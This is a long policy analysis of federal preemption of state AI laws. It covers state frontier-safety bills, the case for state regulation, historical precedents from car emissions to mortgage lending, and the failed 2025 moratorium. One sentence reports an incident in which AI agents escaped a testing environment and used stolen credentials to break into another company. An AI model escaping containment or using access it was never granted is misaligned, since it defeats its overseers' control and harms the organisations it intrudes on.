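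Bullock wants a national rule with licensed auditors, clear penalties and protection for employees who report dangers. Wu and Liu go further and call for a consumer protection agency modeled on the Food and Drug Administration. Few of the people who cite Wu and Liu's cost figures would welcome such an agency.

*The AI Industry's Revealed Preference for a State Patchwork* argues that if the patchwork of state laws did as much damage as AI companies claim, they would offer to accept specific federal safeguards in exchange for preemption. For the most part, they haven't. This suggests that the patchwork bothers them less than they say, but a company might also hold back because it expects to get preemption while conceding less.

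In its March 2025 proposals for the White House's AI action plan, OpenAI urged the federal government to override state laws that risk "bogging down innovation," according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025). By 2026 it was endorsing the Illinois audit law as another route to common rules. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, though it said it would prefer a federal standard. Terms.Law attributes the two companies' differences to their market positions.

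CCIA's stance has changed less. In its 2025 paper, the group asked Congress to preempt "discriminatory" state rules, meaning those that single out AI, and proposed no federal safety rules to replace them. When the White House published its legislative framework in March 2026, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, praised its urgency but warned that "an overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge." In May the group asked Connecticut's governor to veto SB 5, saying it risked "a fragmented regulatory environment," but he signed it.

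In November, Rep. Lori Trahan proposed changing the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause to make the federal standard a floor that states could exceed. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) asked whether CCIA could accept that, since its members would still have to follow every stricter state law.

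## The case for letting states regulate AI

Defenders of state AI laws argue that Congress has written nothing to replace them, that states can learn by trying different rules, that states already govern most of the places where people encounter AI, and that a state can fix a bad law faster than Congress can. These arguments make a strong case for leaving states to regulate how employers, hospitals and the police use AI. The case for state rules on frontier models depends more on Congress's failure to act, so it would weaken considerably if Congress passed a good law.

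### Congress has passed no replacement

Many state officials make some version of this argument:

1. AI can already do serious harm.
2. Congress has passed no general law to prevent it, and may not do so soon.
3. If Congress bars state AI laws without writing rules of its own, people lose protections and get nothing in exchange.
4. Congress should therefore leave state laws alone, at least until it has rules of its own.

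Events in 2026 support the first two premises. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, the attorneys general of 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa cited the break-in when they asked Congress to regulate the industry (Illinois Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans*, 2026). That month, *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterms was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs. President Trump instead signed a voluntary accord with technology executives and called it "morally binding" (Sloan, *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction*, 2026).

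Preemption would at first remove fewer protections than the third premise implies, because few state laws yet bind AI companies directly and older laws on fraud and discrimination would still apply. Its larger effect would be to block laws that states have not yet written. Most companion chatbot laws date from 2026, for example, and the moratorium that the Senate rejected in July 2025 could have blocked most of those.

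The argument works only against preemption without federal rules. James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, called such preemption "legislative malpractice" in Whitford's *Year-end AI law preemption push faces bipartisan opposition from states* (2025). The FRONTIER Act contains federal safety rules, so its opponents need a different argument, such as that those rules are too weak or that the act preempts too much.

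State laws may also make a federal law more likely. The Center for American Progress notes that conflicting court decisions in the 1990s about online platforms' liability helped push Congress to pass Section 230, which shields platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. It expects real conflicts between state AI laws to put similar pressure on Congress. State laws also give AI companies a reason to accept federal rules in exchange for preemption, and a moratorium on state laws would remove much of that incentive.

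### What states have learned from one another

In 1932, Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that a state could serve as a laboratory, trying new policies "without risk to the rest of the country." Applied to AI, the argument is that nobody yet knows which rules work, so states can try different ones, and other legislatures and Congress can copy the successes. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, called the states "laboratories of democracy" at a December debate, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

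Frontier safety rules are a good test of this argument because we can trace provisions from one bill to the next. The first was SB 1047, a demanding California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom commissioned an expert report, and the bill's author, Scott Wiener, introduced the lighter SB 53. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from CSIS, a Washington security and foreign policy think tank, compares these bills with later ones.

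| Provision | First bill to include it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to shut a model down completely | SB 1047 | Absent from the later California, New York, Illinois and Michigan bills |
| Duties on operators of computing clusters | SB 1047 | Absent from the later bills |
| Outside audits | SB 1047 | California and New York took them out of their drafts; Illinois required them |
| Protection for employees who report dangers | SB 1047 | California and Illinois kept it; New York removed it |
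| Loss of control over AI as a catastrophic risk | SB 53 | New York, Illinois and a Massachusetts bill added it |
| Casualty threshold of 50 people instead of 100 | SB 53 | New York, Illinois and a Massachusetts bill adopted it |

States quickly copied from one another's AI laws. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's *The new frontier* reports that New York's RAISE Act initially differed markedly from California's SB 53 in its definitions, duties and penalties. Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and by March 2026 an amendment had brought it close to SB 53. Levy reported that Illinois then revived the audits that both states had dropped, and that its bill passed almost unanimously. The FRONTIER Act also includes audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

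But states learned more about what could pass, which is useful to Congress, than about what works. SB 53 had been in force for less than three months when New York adopted much of it, too little time to tell whether it made anyone safer. CSIS attributes the similarity to the same companies, researchers and advocacy groups taking part in each negotiation. It also found that the bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored what companies already did.

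States that copy each other's laws can also copy their mistakes. SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and the Massachusetts bill all use a threshold of 10^26 computing operations. In May 2026, CSIS found only three models above it, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, in estimates from the research group Epoch AI. The list leaves out Anthropic's Mythos, whose ability to find software flaws had led the White House to consider government reviews of new models weeks earlier. The list is probably incomplete, because companies rarely publish these figures. But if Mythos did fall below the threshold, every state that copied California's definition has the same gap.

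Better evidence should arrive after January 2028, when the Illinois audits begin. If federal law displaced the audits before then, they would produce no evidence. Utah may improve on the Illinois law sooner. Fiefia said lawmakers there were considering mandatory audits and how to prevent conflicts of interest when a company chooses and pays its own auditor. Such conflicts are one of the main weaknesses of the Illinois law.

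Even good data from Illinois would be hard to interpret because the same few companies sell the same models in every state. An audit required by Illinois would affect the model that Texans use, so researchers would have no unaudited group for comparison. Frazier and other supporters of preemption think AI fails Brandeis's condition that an experiment pose no risk to the rest of the country for the same reason. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), described the three states' laws as "essentially a national framework." That helps answer the complaint about a patchwork, but it also means three legislatures have set policy for the whole country.

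State experiments work better when the rules apply to deployers, the organizations that use AI systems. From 2027, employers in Colorado, unlike those in Texas, will have to explain a rejection that software influenced. Employers can follow their own state's rule, and most of the effects will stay local. In a few years, researchers could check whether applicants in Colorado corrected more errors than applicants in Texas.

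### Subjects that states already govern

States license doctors, regulate insurers, run school systems and decide custody disputes, and most police officers work for state or local governments. AI is becoming part of all this work. A rule on whether an insurer may deny a claim based on a software recommendation is mainly an insurance rule, and every state has officials who handle complaints about insurers. Congress has left most insurance regulation to the states since 1945, so no national regulator is ready to take over.

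The Center for American Progress gives other examples:

- New Hampshire and Oregon prohibit police from using real-time biometric identification to watch people in public without a warrant.
- Minnesota and Texas ban political deepfakes for a set period before an election.
- A Texas trial court requires lawyers to certify that they did not use AI to fabricate evidence or citations.

Family courts will face similar questions. If a parent in a custody case submits a fake recording of the other parent's voice, a state judge has to decide what to do about it, usually under state rules of evidence.

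A ban on "state AI laws" could therefore disrupt many policies that have little to do with the AI industry. The White House accepts part of this argument. Its March 2026 framework would preserve some state authority over generally applicable laws, infrastructure siting and state governments' own use of AI, according to the National Governors Association's summary.

The argument from states' authority over areas such as medicine and schools supports Colorado's rules on insurance and New Hampshire's on policing. It does little for SB 53, because that authority has no bearing on who should regulate the training of a frontier model.

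Another objection is that state agencies are too small and know too little. *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (Charles, 2026), published in the conservative outlet Townhall, criticized governors for demanding a role in regulating a technology they admit they don't fully understand. Small staffs and limited expertise are a serious problem for frontier safety, where the federal government has classified intelligence and far more money. They matter less in insurance or medicine. To find out whether an insurer wrongly denied care, investigators need its records and some medical knowledge, but they may not need to know much about how the model works.

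The attorneys general who wrote to Congress in September asked for expert federal oversight of safety testing and for state officials to have "full authority" to enforce the federal rules. Every state already has an attorney general's office that brings consumer protection cases, so Congress would not have to create a new enforcement agency.

### How quickly states can act and correct mistakes

AI changes quickly, so legislators will get some rules wrong and miss some dangers. States can respond in a single legislative session. Congress rarely revisits technology laws, and under a federal ceiling states could not fix gaps while they waited for Congress to act. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general warned that broad preemption would make it harder for states to respond quickly to new risks, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys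 General Opposes Federal Ban*. Fiefia objected even to a three-year bar, because "three years is a lifetime in AI."

The Trump administration's record is evidence that views on AI can change quickly. According to CSIS, the administration spent 2025 opposing state rules on frontier models, considered mandatory pre-release government review after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, and settled on a voluntary system in June. If Congress had enacted a long ban on state AI laws in 2025, it would have locked in a view of the risks that the administration itself began to question within a year.

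Colorado is the main counterexample. Its legislature passed a broad AI law in 2024 and then failed to amend it in 2025, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group. After xAI sued and the Justice Department joined the suit on its side, a federal magistrate judge blocked enforcement on April 27, 2026. Legislators introduced a replacement four days later, and Governor Polis signed it on May 14, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux*.

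Colorado fixed its law before it could do any damage, and a defender of the states could call that a success. But during two years of uncertainty, businesses prepared for duties that never took effect, and applicants for jobs and loans never got the protection the legislature had promised them. The state also couldn't learn how the law worked in practice, because no company ever had to comply with it. Polis still called the replacement "a model for the rest of the country," according to MLex's *Colorado Gov. Polis signs legislation amending state's AI law* (2026).

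States aren't always quick, either. The Texas legislature holds a regular session only every other year. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland told Sloan that parts of an AI order he signed in 2024 were already "antiquated."

A bad state law does less damage than a bad federal ceiling, because it directly binds only one state and leaves the others free to do better. Congress could reduce the risk of a bad ceiling by letting an agency update the federal rules or by setting a date for preemption to expire. An expiration date is more reliable, since an agency might never use its power, but it would not help anyone harmed before that date, which is Fiefia's complaint about the three-year bar.

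### Why different groups defend state laws

Governors of both parties have defended state AI laws, but they want different things from the federal government. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois, a Democrat, wants a federal law much like his state's. When he signed SB 315 in July, he said Congress and the president had been unwilling to act because many were "captive to special interests," the Springfield Business Journal reported. Moore, also a Democrat, sees state action as a response to a lack of federal leadership and told Sloan that governors "cannot just sit on our hands."

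Governor Spencer Cox of Utah, a Republican, supports the Trump administration's push for US dominance in AI, but not at the expense of state safety laws. Nextgov's *Republican governor asserts states’ right to legislate AI* (2026) reported that he was especially concerned about harm to minors. Other Republican governors praised Trump's 2025 budget bill but asked Congress to remove its moratorium on state AI laws, according to the Republican Governors Association. Whittaker (2025), in *Tech Policy 2026 Look Ahead*, called preemption the party's biggest internal divide on technology. Republican states have been writing their own rules for tech platforms, and many of their members of Congress are reluctant to override those rules.

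In the November 2025 letter, state attorneys general opposed a moratorium and asked Congress to work with the states. In the September 2026 letter, attorneys general also opposed preemption, but they called for federal oversight of safety testing and international cooperation to pace AI and prevent "harmful superintelligence." Eleven Republican attorneys general signed the first letter but not the second, those of Idaho, Indiana, Kansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Hampshire, Ohio, Pennsylvania, South Carolina, Tennessee and Utah. Officials decline to sign letters for many reasons, but the pattern suggests that some Republicans who defend state authority don't want an ambitious federal program.

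Advocacy groups differ mainly over which state laws they most want to keep. Common Sense Media focuses on children. California's unions have won state limits on how employers use software to discipline and fire workers, and labor groups were among the opponents of the Great American AI Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Civil liberties and consumer groups were concerned more broadly with corporate power, and Levy reported that they worried a ban on state rules would be a gift to AI giants. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to build on state protections against algorithmic discrimination, a civil-rights concern that Colorado's new law no longer addresses directly.

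These differences affect which compromises could work. The White House said its 2025 executive order would not target state laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud. That partly addresses the concerns of child-safety groups, but it offers much less to a union defending workplace rules or a civil-rights group that wants companies to test hiring software for bias.

### Compromises between state and federal control

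In November 2026, the National Governors Association proposed that the federal government handle national and international risks from AI development, while states protect residents and govern how people and organizations use AI. Its six principles, described in *‘Humans must stay in control’* (Stanciuc, 2026), call for federal and state rules that don't duplicate or conflict with each other. The governors also wanted independent safety reviews of advanced models and urged Congress to be careful about overriding state laws.

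Fiefia proposes a similar division, with the federal government handling catastrophic risks and the states handling children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. His own Utah bill would depart from it by requiring AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents. The two positions are compatible if the bill is a stopgap until Congress acts. Some problems, however, fit both categories. If a state requires a children's chatbot to recognize signs of suicidal thinking, the company may have to retrain the underlying model, in which case a rule about how AI is used would also regulate how it is developed.

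A federal floor would avoid some of these disputes, since states could add protections on either side. Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, said at the December debate that Congress should identify the strongest state protections and match them. Ordinary conflict preemption would then override state rules that directly contradicted federal ones. If Congress adopted audits as strict as those in Illinois, for example, companies would have one demanding standard in most of the country, and few states would have much reason to go further.

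At the same debate, Matt Schruers of CCIA, a technology trade group, called for a standard that companies could follow in all fifty states. He pointed to online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they can use to do it. A federal floor would not prevent new contradictions like these. Courts would have to resolve the worst ones, and companies would still have to track every state's additions.

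Congress could instead preempt state law only on the topics that the federal law actually regulates. A federal rule on incident reporting would replace state incident reporting rules and leave state chatbot laws in force. The Center for American Progress cites two federal privacy bills that would have preempted some state privacy laws while preserving others that protected consumers and civil rights. Neither bill passed. The hard part is defining the topic. If Congress preempted state "audits," Illinois might require a "safety certification" that involved much the same work, and a court would have to decide whether it counted as an audit.

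States could also make their laws more alike without Congress by passing the same model law. They did this with the Uniform Commercial Code, which covers sales and many other business transactions. It was published in 1952, and nearly every state had adopted it by the late 1960s. In *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026), the National Governors Association said its principles should help states build "a shared national approach," and CSIS found that state legislators working on frontier AI had already coordinated their bills.

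A model law would partly answer Frazier's objection that Californians make rules for Texans, because each legislature would decide whether to adopt it. But it could not guarantee uniformity, because any state could change the text. New York, for example, kept a shorter reporting deadline and higher maximum penalties than California even after rewriting the RAISE Act to match SB 53.

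## What happened when Congress overrode state law in other fields

Congress has overridden state law in many industries, and both sides of the AI dispute cite those cases. Thierer listed aviation, railroads, and food and drug safety as precedents for preempting state AI laws. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) drew a more cautious lesson, finding that Congress usually replaced state rules with a federal one, left states some authority, and acted with votes from both parties. The best evidence of preemption's effects comes from mortgages, where it increased risky lending but seemed harmless for several years.

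### When preemption laws pass

Fu and Phillips-Robins think Congress has had three main reasons to preempt state laws on new technology: to keep conflicting laws from splitting a national industry, to stop one state from setting policy for everyone, and to use federal expertise. These are their main cases:

| Field | What led Congress to act | Federal response |
|---|---|---|
| Air travel | Fatal crashes between military and civilian aircraft flying under separate rules | An agency with exclusive control of the airspace (1958) |
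| Car emissions | California's limits, then proposals in New York and Pennsylvania | Federal standards (1965), then preemption with an exception for California (1967) |
| Nuclear power | Safety fears, including reactor accidents in Idaho and Michigan | An independent federal regulator |
| Nutrition labels | Many state labeling bills in the late 1980s | Tough federal rules that states could enforce but not change |
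| Genetically modified food | Vermont's labeling law | A much weaker federal rule, less than a month after Vermont's took effect |

In their account, preemption has the best chance after state laws have begun to conflict but before they are entrenched. At that point, an industry may fear further state laws more than a single federal one, and can strike a deal with people who want regulation. Carmakers first opposed California's emission limits, then argued that California was a special case that other states didn't need to copy. They asked for national standards only when other states began considering their own.

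Fu and Phillips-Robins give no rule for choosing these cases, and all of them ended in preemption. Failed attempts may have had just as much support from industry and both parties. In 2017, for example, the House passed a bill on self-driving cars by voice vote, before state laws were entrenched, but its Senate counterpart, the AV START Act, stalled. The conditions that Fu and Phillips-Robins describe were evidently not enough to secure preemption. The R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* argues that the delay led to deaths.

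Only car emissions and nutrition labels clearly fit the timing described. Vermont was the only state with a law in force on labeling genetically modified food, and the aircraft crashes involved separate military and civilian rules rather than conflicting state rules.

The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 is the best precedent for preemption without new federal rules. Congress reduced federal regulation of airlines' "rates, routes, or services" and barred the states from imposing their own rules instead. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, accepts the precedent but notes that the 2025 moratorium was far broader, since it covered almost any law regulating AI models or automated decisions. Congress had also regulated air fares for forty years by 1978, so it had a good idea of what it would lose by reducing regulation.

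Fu and Phillips-Robins thought the case for federal AI rules was strongest for model development, starting with national security and perhaps transparency. They saw no need to preempt all state AI laws. Events since have mostly supported them. Colorado, the outlier that worried them most, has repealed its broad law, and California, New York and Illinois have adopted nearly the same safety rules. Congress therefore has less conflict among state laws to resolve than carmakers' lobbyists could cite in 1967, but it also has existing state text it could copy.

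### Car emissions and California's waiver

The Clean Air Act generally bars states from setting emission standards for new vehicles because cars are built for a national market, and different standards in each state would raise the cost of making, selling and servicing them (Congressional Research Service, 2007). California, which regulated first, can ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a waiver to set stricter standards, and the agency must grant it except in limited circumstances. Other states may adopt California's standards but can't write their own, so carmakers face at most two sets of rules.

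In 2003, Senator Kit Bond of Missouri persuaded Congress to order a study of California's emissions rules, which he said might drive a lawn mower engine manufacturer to move 22,000 jobs overseas. The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) concluded that the original reasons for California's separate standards remained valid. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Challenge to State's Clean-Air Rules Rebuffed*, the panel called the state "a proving ground" for technologies that helped the whole country. California Healthline's *State Air Rules Found To Benefit Public Health* reported that the panel also judged that the benefits outweighed the added cost and complexity. This is good evidence for letting one state experiment, although nobody could observe how fast the technology would have improved without California's standards.

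Waivers are vulnerable because they depend on federal officials. The EPA has granted California more than 75, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Preliminary Injunction in Lawsuit Challenging Trump Administration’s Attack* (2026). In February 2025 the agency reclassified three of them as "rules," which let Congress repeal them by simple majority that June. The agency tried to do the same with six more in the summer of 2026, according to the court's opinion in *California v. U.S. Env't Prot. Agency*. On September 2 a federal judge ordered it to withdraw or correct those reclassifications. In November, senior Republican senators asked an appeals court to overturn the ruling, Shepardson (2026) reported in *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling*. California is also suing over the 2025 repeals.

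Congress could give California a waiver for frontier AI safety like its waiver for car emissions. California legislated first, and other states could then choose between its rules and the federal ones. But a laboratory can measure a car's emissions in grams of pollutant per mile, and nobody has a comparable measure of whether one AI safety plan is stricter than another. An agency that disliked California's AI rules could therefore easily argue that they added nothing. A carmaker can also sell different versions of a car in California and Texas, which a frontier developer can't cheaply do with a model.

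### Health privacy under a federal floor

Congress passed the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) in 1996 and gave itself three years to write a health privacy law. It missed the deadline, so the Department of Health and Human Services wrote the rules, and most hospitals and doctors had to comply by April 2003.

The federal health privacy rules set a floor, so a hospital must also follow state laws that protect patients' privacy more strongly, while weaker state laws give way where they conflict with the federal rules. Under the regulations, a state provision is "more stringent" if, for example, it forbids a disclosure that the federal rules would allow or gives patients more access to their own records. Lawyers therefore compare individual provisions and don't have to decide which government's law is stricter overall. A federal floor for AI could use the same method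 for incident reporting deadlines, but the method would work less well for audit requirements that differ in both frequency and depth.

Texas used this freedom in 2011 to extend privacy duties to many businesses that HIPAA doesn't cover. HIPAA gives patients no right to sue, but Connecticut's highest court held in 2014 that HIPAA doesn't preempt patients' negligence claims under state law. State attorneys general have been able to enforce the federal rules since 2009.

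Stricter state laws also had a drawback. Miller and Tucker (2009), in *Privacy Protection and Technology Diffusion*, estimated that state limits on releasing patient information reduced hospitals' adoption of electronic records by more than 24 percent. These records are most useful when hospitals can exchange them. But an equally strict national rule might have slowed adoption just as much.

HIPAA is a good model for rules on AI deployers, because a hospital in Texas can follow Texas law without changing how a hospital in Ohio works. It's a weaker model for rules on developers, because under a floor like the one Trahan has proposed, the strictest state rule on training could in effect become the national rule.

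### Spam and medical devices under a federal ceiling

More than thirty states had laws on unwanted commercial email by 2003. California had just passed one of the toughest, which would have required advertisers to get permission before emailing people. Congress responded with the CAN-SPAM Act, which took effect on January 1, 2004, the same day California's law was due to take effect. The federal act lets advertisers email people until they opt out, as long as the messages don't mislead them about the sender or the contents.

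States kept their laws against "falsity or deception" in commercial email, along with general laws on matters such as fraud and trespass. In 2006 a federal appeals court read the falsity-or-deception exception narrowly, holding that the act preempted an Oklahoma law as applied to emails with minor, immaterial errors.

Spam continued after 2004, much of it from senders who ignored the law or were outside the country, and email providers' filters were the main thing keeping it out of inboxes. California's law might have done no better against those senders, but we can't tell, because Congress overrode it before it took effect. We would likewise be unable to tell how well the Illinois audits work if Congress replaced them before 2028.

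For medical devices, how much state law the federal statute displaces depends on how closely the federal government has examined the product. In 1976, partly in response to well-publicized accidents, Congress barred state requirements "different from, or in addition to" federal ones. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let injury claims proceed over a device that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared because it was similar to an older one, a process that took about 20 hours. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court held that the statute bars most injury claims over the design of a device that the FDA has approved after a full safety review, which took an average of 1,200 hours.

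Patients can still sue a manufacturer that violates federal requirements. But if the FDA's full review misses a defect in a device, patients it injures may get no compensation.

No AI model goes through a review like the FDA's. Illinois auditors will check whether a developer complies with a law that largely lets it write its own safety plan, which is closer to the FDA's 20-hour device review than to its 1,200-hour one. By the logic of the device cases, Congress would not use such audits to block lawsuits by people harmed by a model. It might reasonably block those lawsuits if federal experts had thoroughly tested the model for the danger in question.

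### National banks and state lending laws

North Carolina passed the first comprehensive state law against predatory mortgage lending in 1999. By the end of 2007, thirty states and the District of Columbia had some kind of statute on subprime mortgages, according to White, Reid and colleagues in *The Impact of State Anti-Predatory Lending Laws on the Foreclosure Crisis*. The stronger laws restricted practices such as penalties for early repayment and lending without checking whether borrowers could repay.

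In 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, exempted those banks and their subsidiaries from most state lending laws without a vote by Congress. State laws on contracts, debt collection and taxes still applied to national banks, and independent mortgage companies still had to follow the lending laws. Researchers could therefore compare the exempt lenders with those still subject to the lending laws.

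Ding, Quercia and colleagues (2010), in *The Preemption Effect*, did this with about 1.1 million risky mortgages that lenders had sold to investors. Before 2004, the odds of default on a national bank's fixed-rate refinancing loan were 0.653 times as high in states with strong lending laws as in states without them. Afterward they were about 0.86 times as high, a rise of 32 percent. The comparable figure for independent mortgage companies rose by about 10 percent, which the researchers took as the general trend. Dividing one change by the other gives

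(0.86 / 0.653) / 1.10 ≈ 1.20,

so they attributed a 20 percent increase in the odds of default to preemption.

That figure is less solid than it looks. The 2010 report found almost no effect on adjustable-rate refinancing loans and no clear effect on loans for buying a home. Yet the journal version, *The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2012), called the results most robust for adjustable-rate refinancing loans. The 2010 data also left out loans that borrowers had paid off or defaulted on before December 2006. A program for state attorneys general apparently funded the work, according to Americans for Financial Reform's *New Study Finds that Preemption Resulted in More Defaults and Riskier Lending* (2010), and state attorneys general tend to favor state enforcement.

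*Credit-Induced Boom and Bust* (Di Maggio and Kermani, 2016) provides stronger evidence. It compares counties where national banks made many loans with counties where they made few, in states with and without lending laws, before and after the OCC acted in 2004. The counties had followed similar trends until then. In states with lending laws, preemption raised annual lending by 11 to 15 percent more in the counties with the most national bank lending than in those with the least. House prices and local employment also rose faster where national banks lent the most, and later fell more sharply.

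Preemption reduced missed payments in those counties by about 30 percent during the boom and increased them by a similar amount during the recession. Di Maggio and Kermani think easier credit helped households avoid default at first but left them more vulnerable in the recession.

Someone evaluating preemption in 2006 would have found more lending, more jobs and fewer missed payments, and would probably have called it a success. Similarly, if Congress barred state AI safety rules for three years and nothing went wrong, that would be weak evidence that the rules had been unnecessary, especially if the main danger is a rare catastrophe.

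Preemption also affected lenders that it did not cover. *Partial Deregulation and Competition* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2019) found that national banks began making more loans with penalties for early repayment. Where those banks had a large market share, their competitors responded by offering loans with other risky features that state law did not restrict, and attracted borrowers with low introductory rates. Some lenders also switched to national charters. A federal AI law that freed only some companies from state rules might likewise push their competitors to take more risks, though nobody has tested this.

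In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act narrowed the OCC's power to preempt state consumer laws, but the dispute continues. In May 2026 the agency declared in its *Preemption Determination on State Interest-on-Escrow Laws* (2026) that federal law overrides state laws on interest for money that homeowners set aside for taxes and insurance. Ten states sued in August (Finkelstein, 2026, *States sue OCC over mortgage escrow interest pre-emption*). Critics accuse the OCC of reviving the approach that Congress had curtailed (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC preemption moves could be headed for Supreme Court*). A similar fight is likely if Congress gives an agency broad power to preempt state AI laws.

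The mortgage case resembles a moratorium on state AI laws because weaker federal oversight replaced binding state rules. But the state lending laws restricted specific loan terms, while the frontier safety laws mostly require disclosure. Removing the AI laws would probably change companies' behavior less, at least until states adopted stricter ones.

### Why AI may not follow the same pattern

AI changes much faster than cars or mortgages did. Carmakers could design to the same emission limit for years, but the states' computing threshold for frontier models may already be out of date. Fu and Phillips-Robins advise Congress to take small steps and revisit the boundary between federal and state power as the technology develops. That is sensible, but Congress might not revisit the boundary unless the law has an expiration date.

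AI also lacks an established federal regulator like the OCC for national banks or the FDA for medical devices. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models and writes guidance, but it lacks comparable powers over AI companies. Congress can create a regulator and preempt state law at the same time, as it did for air travel in 1958. For AI, the danger is that preemption would take effect before the new agency has enough staff and experience to do its job.

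Congress might reduce that danger by doing what it did with nutrition labels, where it set uniform rules but let states enforce them. State attorneys general have already asked for a similar role in enforcing federal AI rules.

A strong federal regulator might also disappoint companies that want preemption so they can move faster. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that critics blame both the FDA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for slowing innovation more than safety requires. A developer can challenge or work around one state's bad rule, but a federal agency that is slow to approve models could delay their release in every state.

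## The failed attempts of 2025 to bar state AI laws

Republican leaders in Congress tried twice in 2025 to stop states from enforcing AI laws, and both times they offered almost no federal rules as a replacement. In the summer they put a moratorium in President Trump's budget bill. The Senate removed it by a vote of 99 to 1, though it had come much closer to passing than that vote suggests. In November they tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill, and gave up after about two weeks.

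| Date in 2025 | What happened to the moratorium |
|---|---|
| May 22 | The House passes the budget bill with a ten-year bar, 215 to 214 |
| June 5 | A Senate committee ties the bar to broadband money |
| June 21 | The Senate parliamentarian allows it |
| June 26 | Senators say the parliamentarian has reopened the review and wants a rewrite |
| June 27 | The parliamentarian allows the provision again |
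| June 29 | Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn agree on a five-year version |
| June 30 | Blackburn abandons the deal |
| July 1 | The Senate strikes the moratorium, 99 to 1 |

### The ten-year bar in the House bill

The moratorium took up about four pages of *H.R. 1*, a U.S. House of Representatives bill on taxes and spending. Section 43201 would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Legislatures could still have passed such laws, but nobody could have enforced them until 2035.

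The definition of an automated decision system went well beyond what most people call AI and could include an insurer's pricing formula. It covered any process based on machine learning, statistics or data analytics that produces a score, classification or recommendation to "materially influence or replace human decision making."

States could still enforce any provision that carried a criminal penalty, an exception that House Republicans added shortly before the vote, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. They could also enforce laws that helped AI spread, but only if a law met all of these conditions:

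1. Its primary purpose and effect were to remove legal obstacles to AI, help people deploy it, or streamline procedures such as permits and procurement so that people would adopt it faster.
2. It placed no substantive requirement on AI, such as a rule on design, documentation or liability, unless federal law imposed the same requirement or a generally applicable law treated comparable non-AI systems the same way.
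3. Any fee or bond was reasonable, based on cost, and the same for comparable systems.

The second condition did little to protect generally applicable laws because a law also had to meet the other two. A state fraud statute treats AI like any other product, but it would have failed the first condition because its main purpose isn't to promote AI. To enforce it against an AI company, the state would have had to argue that the statute doesn't "regulate" AI at all. Courts might well have agreed, but the text didn't settle the question.

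### Why the Senate tied the moratorium to broadband

Republicans were using budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster. The Senate's Byrd rule bars provisions from these bills if they don't affect the budget, or if their effect on it is merely incidental to another policy goal. The parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises senators on which provisions qualify.

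Under the Byrd rule, a provision can pass if it is a "necessary term or condition" of federal spending. The House paired its moratorium with $500 million for the Commerce Department to modernize its computer systems. Weil (2025) argued in *The House Reconciliation Bill's AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule* that it "strains credulity" to call a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws a necessary condition of that upgrade.

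Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, needed to link the money more closely to the states. The committee used the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion federal fund for internet access. The bill would add $500 million to BEAD for AI projects, and states would have to comply with the moratorium to receive funding. Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025) said this "smoothed the path" to the parliamentarian's approval.

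The Senate version also dropped the exception for criminal laws. The Center for American Progress warned that it could have blocked a Utah law that extends the definition of child sexual abuse material to AI-generated images.

### Whether $500 million or $42.45 billion was at risk

Cruz described the moratorium as a voluntary "temporary pause." According to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding* (2025), the committee said that states had to pause their AI rules only if they took some of the new $500 million. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's top Democrat, said the bill held all $42 billion "hostage." According to a source cited in Axios' *Senators say parliamentarian has reopened AI pause review* (2025), the parliamentarian's concern was also which funds the ban affected.

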